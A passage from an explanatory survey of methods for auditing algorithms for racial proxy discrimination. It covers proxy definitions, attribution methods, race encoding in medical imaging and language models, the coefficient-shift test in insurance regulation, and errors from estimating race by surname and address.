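Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) adapted the definition to weighted sums in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. A part of the model can include any fraction of each term. Its association is its squared correlation with race, and its influence is its variance divided by the output's variance. They trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables. The single input most closely tied to the communities' racial make-up had an association of 0.73, while a combination of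 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

Yeom and colleagues also studied the Chicago police score, for which Tan and colleagues' surrogate had found no direct use of race. They did not have the tool's code, so they fitted a linear surrogate that explained about 80 percent of the variation in scores. No part of the surrogate with an association with race of 0.04 or more had an influence on the score above 0.05. At an association of 0.02, which is a correlation of about 0.14, the strongest part had an influence of 0.23. Whether the surrogate counts as using a proxy for race therefore depends on the thresholds. The real tool could also contain a stronger proxy, since the surrogate left about 20 percent of the variation unexplained.

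### Removing the information about race from every input

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to test a tool without seeing how it works. The auditor alters the inputs other than race until none of them predicts race, then runs the unchanged tool on the altered data. For a numerical input, the auditor gives all racial groups the same distribution while keeping each person's rank within their own group. With two groups, each person's value becomes the midpoint between the two groups' values at that rank.

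Suppose three people in group A have 2, 4 and 6 prior arrests, and three in group B have 0, 2 and 4. We then give both groups the same counts by changing the lowest in each to 1, the middle to 3 and the highest to 5. A tool that rates people with three or more arrests as high risk changes its rating for one of the six, the person in group B whose count rose from 2 to 3. Race therefore has some indirect influence on the ratings, although swapping only people's race would change none of them.

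Adler and colleagues measure influence either as the fall in the tool's accuracy or as the share of outputs that change. The share of outputs is the better guide to whether a tool depends on race, because altering the inputs can make the tool more accurate, for example by raising the rating of someone who was later arrested. Accuracy would then rise even though the rating depended on race.

Adler and colleagues tested their method on a file in which input B was always twice input A, with a decision tree trained to use only A. Randomising one input at a time showed no influence for B. Removing B's information with their method cut the tree's accuracy from 100 to 53 percent. That result is correct for a measure of indirect influence, but it means that a large influence for race on this measure is not evidence that a tool uses race directly.

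They also trained three kinds of model on records of 38,624 prisoners released in 1994 from prisons in 15 US states, to predict new arrests within three years. In all three, the most influential inputs were prior arrests, age at release and time served. Sex, drug or alcohol abuse, and disciplinary infractions in prison were among the least influential. The paper's discussion of these results does not mention race. On US census data about income, race had a small influence on all the models, and removing it left 92 percent of one decision tree's predictions unchanged.

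The method alters inputs one at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove all the information about race. In the town with two districts, it would remove none, because district and housing each have the same distribution in both groups. The altered data would be identical to the original, and the audit would show no influence of race.

### Dividing a score among correlated inputs

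Attribution methods split an individual's score among the inputs. A common one uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method starts from the average score, adds the person's inputs one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's changes.

The result depends on how the method fills in inputs it has not yet added. It can draw their values from people who share the inputs already added, which keeps the correlations in the data, or from everyone, which breaks them.

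In the earlier driving-licence example, count a high rating as 1 and a low rating as 0. The average is 0.5, and 90 percent of group A has no licence. The table divides the rating of a person in group A without a licence:

| Missing inputs | Race added first | Race added second | Credit to race | Credit to licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations kept | +0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Correlations broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

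When the method keeps the correlations between inputs, knowing that someone belongs to group A raises the expected rating from 0.5 to 0.9. The method therefore gives race two-fifths of the credit for the rating, even though the rating does not use race.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), where two inputs always match and the function ignores one of them. A method that keeps the correlation gives the ignored input half the credit. They argue that an attribution should describe what happens when someone sets one input to a given value and leaves the others alone, which requires breaking the correlation. In their experiments with linear models, the method that breaks the correlation came closer to the true contributions. This result was almost guaranteed, because they defined the true contribution as an input's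 weight times its distance from its average, which is what that method calculates for a linear model.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that breaking correlations ignores how inputs affect each other outside the program. If policing gives one group longer arrest records and a tool uses those records, a method that breaks correlations still attributes none of the score to race, so it is suited only to testing whether the tool uses race directly. Auditors need to check whether their software keeps or breaks correlations. According to Janzing and colleagues, the theory behind SHAP, a popular package, kept correlations, but the package's calculations broke them as an approximation.

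### Race in medical images

Many studies in medical imaging examine the difference between a model containing information about race and using it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could identify patients' race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. They also took networks trained to detect disease and retrained only the last layer to predict race. The preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), reports that one such test on chest X-rays scored 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that diagnostic models risk basing decisions on race.

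Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that this test cannot show whether a model uses race. Suppose a network extracts two unrelated features with the same spread from each image, and disease depends on their sum while race depends on their difference. A retrained last layer could recover race perfectly from the two features, but the disease score would be uncorrelated with race. In Datta and colleagues' terms, the features are associated with race, but the test does not show whether that information influences the diagnosis.

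Later evidence suggests that diagnostic models make little use of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises research in which models trained to diagnose disease contained about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If training on diagnoses had taught the models to rely on race, they would probably contain more. The information may also come from other patient characteristics. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race was harder than age or sex to predict from heart ultrasounds, and that the predictions seemed to rely on known confounders.

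In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether classifiers use patient characteristics to find disease, using 230,697 images. They subtracted the part of each model's features that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, then trained a new classifier to find disease from what remained. The features predicted race with a score of 0.83, but removing race lowered the score for disease by only 0.0015. The features predicted heart failure less well, with a score of 0.774, but removing it lowered the score for disease by more, 0.018.

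Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier, so their result shows that accurate diagnosis hardly needs the racial signal, but the original classifier could still have used race. Similarly, a surrogate without race can predict COMPAS scores almost as well as one with it. Kim and colleagues also didn't remove the signal completely. A neural network could still recover race from the altered features with a score of 0.91, though a check with a nonlinear method again ranked race near the bottom of the characteristics tested.

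Accuracy gaps between racial groups averaged 0.069, far larger than the effect of removing race, and the models most dependent on race did not have the largest gaps. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, however, finds that models for X-rays, eye scans and skin images encode information about race, age and sex, and argues that this encoding leads to unfair gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking this by measuring whether models that encode a characteristic more strongly are also less fair.

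### Names and dialect in language models

Han and colleagues could explicitly state each simulated patient's race in their kidney study. Real job applications and loan requests rarely state race, so an auditor testing a language model that judges people usually has no race field to change. Auditors change names instead, following a 2004 experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and identical résumés.

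*AgentFairBench* (2026) gave four models 30 names with no other information, and all four identified the intended race every time. But two of the models also rated the Black-sounding names as the least familiar, and names can suggest social class as well. If swapping a name changes a decision, the model might therefore be responding to race, class or familiarity. To isolate race, an auditor would need names that differ in race but suggest the same status.

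Studies that swap names have found bias in different directions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names, and another in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on short, neutral self-descriptions. All 19 rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with white names, though the gap for Black names was small and not significant in any single model.

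The format of the test may explain some of the disagreement. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) gave five current models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests, and switching between rating and ranking changed the results about as much as changing the name did.

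Stating a person's race can also give a different result from implying it through a name. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared the two in moral dilemmas and found that most models had less net bias with names than with explicit labels. An auditor who adds a race label to an application is therefore not testing the model as an employer would use it.

Text can still indicate a person's race after their name is removed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged writers' traits differently depending on whether the writers used African American or standard American English, and that the difference grew when the models saw both versions together. Other researchers found that nine models with public weights could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés that had no identifying details. An auditor who finds that names have no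 effect would still need to vary the writing, but changing the dialect can also change how formal or educated the writer sounds.

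## Screening inputs for proxies and retraining with race

Running a tool on altered inputs shows which inputs move the score, but not why they have their weights. Unemployment may get a large weight because it predicts new arrests among people of the same race. It may also get part of that weight because the developer left race out and unemployment partly substitutes for it in the formula. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs the training data: inputs, outcomes and each person's race. A developer has at least the inputs and outcomes, and a regulator may be able to demand them.

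### Predicting race from the inputs

The simplest screen measures how well each input predicts race. Lenders already do this, and some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables, but regulators have not told them how strong an association is too strong. Sharma (2026) proposes a rule in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

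The rule concerns an input's *proxy capacity*, or how well someone could infer a person's race from it. The analyst divides the input's values into regions, such as ten income ranges with equal numbers of people, and calculates what share of the people in each region belong to a given racial group. If the largest share reaches a threshold, the input counts as a proxy for membership in that group.

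Sharma uses the largest share because an average can hide an input that reveals race for only some people. In one simulation, a group made up 20 percent of the population but 78 percent of one region, even though the correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02. Using smaller regions makes it easier to find small clusters of one group but causes more false alarms. In the extreme case, a region containing one person always belongs entirely to one group.

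A single threshold for every group would be much harder to reach for small groups. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence *B*, which is how many times more common a region's values are among members of the group than among everyone else. If the group makes up a share π of the population, the threshold is

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With *B* at 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A 95 percent threshold for the smaller group would require a *B* of about 614.

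The choice of *B* can decide whether an input counts as a proxy. In census survey data from California, people recorded as "some other race" made up 11.7 percent of the sample but at least 29 percent of those without a high school diploma. With *B* at 3, the threshold is 28 percent and education counts as a proxy. With *B* at 19, the value in Sharma's simulations, the threshold is 72 percent and education passes easily. Sharma leaves the choice to each company and suggests accepted inputs, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender could therefore pick a value that lets the inputs it already uses pass.

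The rule also checks inputs one at a time. In the earlier example of a town with two districts, district and housing would both pass, although together they usually reveal a person's race. An analyst can catch such combinations by training a model to predict race from all the inputs together. But a tool with many inputs will nearly always fail that test.

Even if a tool's inputs predicted race perfectly, that would show only that proxy use is possible. Suppose two counties each have 500 people in group A and 500 in group B, and 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have no job. In the first county, 40 percent of people without a job and 20 percent of people with one have a new arrest, whatever their race. In the second, both rates are 10 percentage points higher for group A. Unemployment predicts race equally well in both counties, but a formula that leaves race out gives it extra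 weight only in the second. An analyst has to look at the outcomes to tell the counties apart.

### Comparing coefficients with and without race

The coefficient-shift test does this by fitting two models of the outcome *Y*. *Z* is the suspected proxy, *W* stands for the other inputs and *R* is race:

$$Y = a + bZ + cW + \text{error}$$

$$Y = a' + b'Z + c'W + \rho R + \text{error}$$

If *b* and *b′* differ, *Z*'s coefficient in the first model reflected some of the association between race and the outcome. This is omitted-variable bias from leaving out race.

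The second county has the following records:

| | People | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no job | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Group A, job | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Group B, no job | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Group B, job | 400 | 80 (20%) |

The best model without race predicts a 22 percent chance of arrest for people with a job and adds 26 points for people without one. The best model with race starts at 20 percent, adds 20 points for having no job and adds 10 for being in group A. Including race therefore lowers the coefficient on unemployment from 26 points to 20, because 6 of those points came from unemployment standing in for race. In the first county, the coefficient is 20 in both models.

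If the developer deploys the model without race, the tool never receives a person's race. The developer uses the second model only to find the proxy. Its 10 points for group A reflect who has a new arrest in the county, not how the tool calculates a score.

The test works only if both models are fitted to real outcomes. Suppose an analyst fits them to the deployed tool's scores instead. Everyone with a job scores 22 and everyone without one scores 48, so the coefficient on unemployment is 26 whether or not the model includes race, and the race coefficient is zero. The analyst would find no shift in the unemployment coefficient, although the tool uses unemployment partly as a proxy for race.

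### Credit scores and car insurance claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, ran the test on outcomes in a study that Congress ordered. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) examines scores that car insurers calculate from people's credit histories to predict claims. According to an FTC statement (2007), the data came from five companies that together had 27 percent of the US car insurance market in 2000.

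African Americans and Hispanics tended to have lower scores, which indicate higher risk. In the data, 26 percent of African Americans had scores in the lowest tenth. Adding the scores to a model of claims raised the average predicted risk by 10 percent for African Americans and 4.2 percent for Hispanics. When the model also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were 8.9 and 3.5 percent. The FTC attributed the differences, about a ninth of the original increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics, to the scores acting as a proxy.

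The effect was largest for comprehensive coverage, which pays for losses such as theft. People in the lowest tenth of scores posed 1.95 times the risk of people in the highest tenth before the controls were added, and 1.74 times after. For coverage of damage to other people's property, the FTC found no proxy effect, and the estimated risk of the lowest tenth rose slightly when the model included race.

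The result for comprehensive coverage may overstate how far the scores acted as a proxy for race itself. The FTC's measure of local risk came from accident claims, so it was a poor guide to local car theft. Race and neighbourhood income could have accounted for some of the theft risk that this measure missed. A model that includes race can therefore produce a false proxy effect, just as a surrogate can produce a false race effect.

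The FTC also found that scores predicted claims within each racial group, so they could not be only a proxy for race. It concluded that the proxy effect was small, but this does not mean the racial gap was small. Most of the 10 percent increase for African Americans remained after the controls. In a response published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the agency of playing down its own findings about racial impact. The criticism is fair if the concern is who pays more, but not if the question is only whether credit history gets its weight in the model by acting as a proxy for race.

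### Colorado's draft rule

A September 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would require life insurers to run a version of this test. It covers insurers that use non-traditional information, such as credit history or purchasing habits, to decide whom to insure and at what price.

An insurer would first estimate each applicant's race and check for racial gaps. It could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums, it would have to fit models with and without race and compare the coefficient on each non-traditional input. If a coefficient differed at all between the two models, the insurer would have to treat that input as unfairly discriminatory and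 fix the problem.

"At all" is too strict, because adding almost any variable to a regression changes the other coefficients slightly. The choice of outcome is a more basic problem, because Colorado's models predict the insurer's own approvals and premiums, not deaths or claims. As the county example shows, adding race to a complete and correct model of a tool's scores doesn't shift the other coefficients, even when an input is a proxy. They would shift mainly when the model left out something the insurer used or gave an input the wrong form. The draft test could therefore clear a real proxy and flag a harmless input.

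Colorado has not put the draft into force. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, an undated notice from an insurance services company, the state has not yet adopted testing standards, so life, car and health insurers do not have to describe such tests in their annual reports. In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed a looser version of the draft with more choice of control variables. In July 2024, New York's regulator issued guidance that encourages insurers to test for racial disparities but does not prescribe a method.

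Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, replace "any difference" with a requirement that the shift be statistically significant and more than 10 percent of the original coefficient. They tried this on car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois companies, which ProPublica published in 2017. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, so prices varied only by company and ZIP code. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for average insurance losses in each ZIP code, and "race" was whether most residents of the ZIP code were non-white.

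Huang and Hooker found that the usual formula greatly overstates the standard error of the shift because it treats the two coefficients as if they came from separate datasets. Both come from the same prices, and their errors mostly cancel. The corrected standard error was 92 percent smaller on average. None of the 34 shifts was significant with the usual formula, but all were with the corrected one, and 16 companies also exceeded the 10 percent limit.

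These 16 results are weak evidence of proxy use, because the models predict prices instead of claims. The models also include only the state's loss figure and whether the ZIP code is in Chicago, and on average they explain 44 percent of the variation in prices. The shifts show that local losses and racial composition overlap as predictors of price, but not that the insurers used the state's figure or that it stood in for race in their formulas.

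### Training with race and scoring without it

A developer who deletes a proxy also loses the information it provides about risk within each group. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose keeping the input and removing only the part of its weight that comes from race. The developer trains the model with race included, so that the race variable captures race's association with the outcome. When scoring people, the developer then enters the same value for race for everyone, such as the average.

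In the second county, the model trained with race adds 20 points for having no job. Half the people are in group A, so everyone gets 5 of the 10 points for race. The score is 25 for people with a job and 45 for people without one. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Model | Average score, group A | Average score, group B | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each person's race | 46.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 0.2090 |
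| Leaves race out | 42.8 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 0.2106 |
| Trained with race, same value for all | 41.0 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 0.2115 |

Compared with leaving race out, the remedy narrows the gap by about a quarter and raises the squared error by 0.4 percent. The remaining gap of 12 points exists because more people in group A have no job.

The same score also no longer corresponds to the same arrest rate in both groups. Everyone without a job gets 45, but 50 percent of them in group A and 40 percent in group B have a new arrest. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, the lower score for group A may be closer to the truth. If an unrecorded factor raises group A's risk, the tool now understates that risk. The developer cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

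With only one input, the remedy would not change any decision based on rank, because people without a job would still rank above people with one. With more inputs, it can change the order. If a missed court date adds 23 points in both models and is unrelated to race and employment, the model without race gives 26 points to an unemployed person with no missed dates and 23 to an employed person with one missed date. The remedy lowers the unemployed person's score to 20, which puts them below the employed person.

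Yang and Dobbie tested this approach on data about defendants awaiting trial in New York City. In their simulations, it led to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than commonly used algorithms did.

The FTC had less success when it tried three ways of building new insurance scores. The first included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in the model during development. The second used data on non-Hispanic white customers alone, so that credit history could not stand in for race. The third gave less weight to inputs with large racial differences. None produced a score that still predicted claims well and had smaller racial gaps. This fits the FTC's finding of a small proxy effect, because removing the part of an input's weight that comes from race changes little when that part is small.

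Sharma's alternative is to alter the proxy. Developers train a separate model to calculate a correction for each person from the other inputs, so that the proxy reveals less about race. In the California data, the main model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Deleting education lowered its chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. With one type of correction model, the altered input kept between 51 and 89 percent of education's contribution at the three strongest settings. But the method alters one input at a time, so combinations of inputs can still reveal race.

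Sharma writes that nobody has definitively established whether using demographic data during development is legal. US law restricts treating people differently because of race, and a developer who trains with race has used it to set the weights. Some people will score higher, and others lower, than if the developer had ignored race. The developer could respond that the finished tool gives two people with the same other inputs the same score, so it would pass a test that changed only race. A court that finds race in the training code should still ask what value the tool receives for race when it scores someone, because including race in the training model does not establish that the tool uses race directly.

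### When race is only an estimate

Many companies do not record race, and US lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages. Regulators and companies therefore estimate it, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines two numbers for each racial group *k*: *N*, the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group, and *L*, the share of the group's members who live in the person's area. The estimated probability of belonging to group A is

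$$\text{probability of A} = \frac{N_A L_A}{\text{total of } N_k L_k \text{ over all groups}}$$

Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are in group A and 40 percent are in group B. A neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group A and 1 in every 10,000 members of group B. For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of being in group A is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 4}{0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1} = 0.86$$

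The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near each other. A newer version, which Colorado's draft requires, adds first names.

### How wrong labels change the results

Analysts often label each person with the most likely race and put the label into a regression. The people labelled A then include some members of group B, and the reverse. With two groups, and errors unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, the measured gap is

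$$\text{measured gap} = \big[P(A \mid \text{labelled } A) - P(A \mid \text{labelled } B)\big] \times \text{true gap}$$

In the second county, 46 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B have a new arrest, a gap of 22 points. If the labels are right for a random 80 percent of each group, the rates are 41.6 percent for people labelled A and 28.4 percent for people labelled B, and the gap shrinks to 13.2 points.

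The faulty labels damage the coefficient-shift test more. With true race in the model, the race coefficient is 10 and the unemployment coefficient falls from 26 to 20. With the faulty labels, the race coefficient is only 4.4 and the unemployment coefficient falls only to 24.4. The shift drops from 23 percent of the original coefficient to 6 percent, which is below Huang and Hooker's limit, so unemployment would pass even though its role as a proxy has not changed.

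Errors that follow geography can instead exaggerate the gap. Suppose car insurance costs $600 in the north of a town and $500 in the south, whatever the driver's race. Groups A and B are the same size, and 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B live in the north, so A pays $40 more on average. If the software labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B, the measured gap is $100. The formula above, which would give $16, does not apply because wrongly labelled people tend to pay the price typical of their label.

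*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, published in March 2026, finds both effects in real data. The researchers took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of that age and gender in the voter's ZIP code. They then estimated each voter's race from name and address.

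Of the voters whom the software labelled Black, 74 percent were Black. The paper calls this figure accuracy, but the figure leaves out the Black voters whom the software missed. The software correctly labelled only 65 percent of Black voters, and it labelled most of the rest white.

The researchers separated the effect of mixing the groups from the effect of errors linked to price. The table shows how much monthly premiums differ from those of white voters, in dollars.

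| Group | Reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing alone would have shrunk every gap, but with the real premiums, estimated race made the Asian and Hispanic gaps too small and the Black gap 29 percent too large. After adjusting for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the Black gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

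Geography probably explains much of the excess. The software exaggerated racial differences between neighbourhoods. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above its expected number, the software labelled about 122 more people Black. Premiums in these data vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so errors that vary by ZIP code easily become correlated with price. The study's gaps are therefore a demanding test of estimated race, and errors could matter less for a score that depends little on where people live.

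An analyst can correct for random errors if a sample with known race shows how common they are. Sharma does this by lowering the threshold for proxy capacity. If the software gives members of a group an average probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region where 95 percent of people belong to the group will appear to have only 86 percent. But this correction fails when the input being tested was also used to estimate race. Someone who uses addresses to guess race, and then tests whether ZIP code is a proxy for race, will find a strong association partly because the guesses were based on location. A trusted third party could avoid this problem by holding people's reported race and running the tests without passing it to the company.
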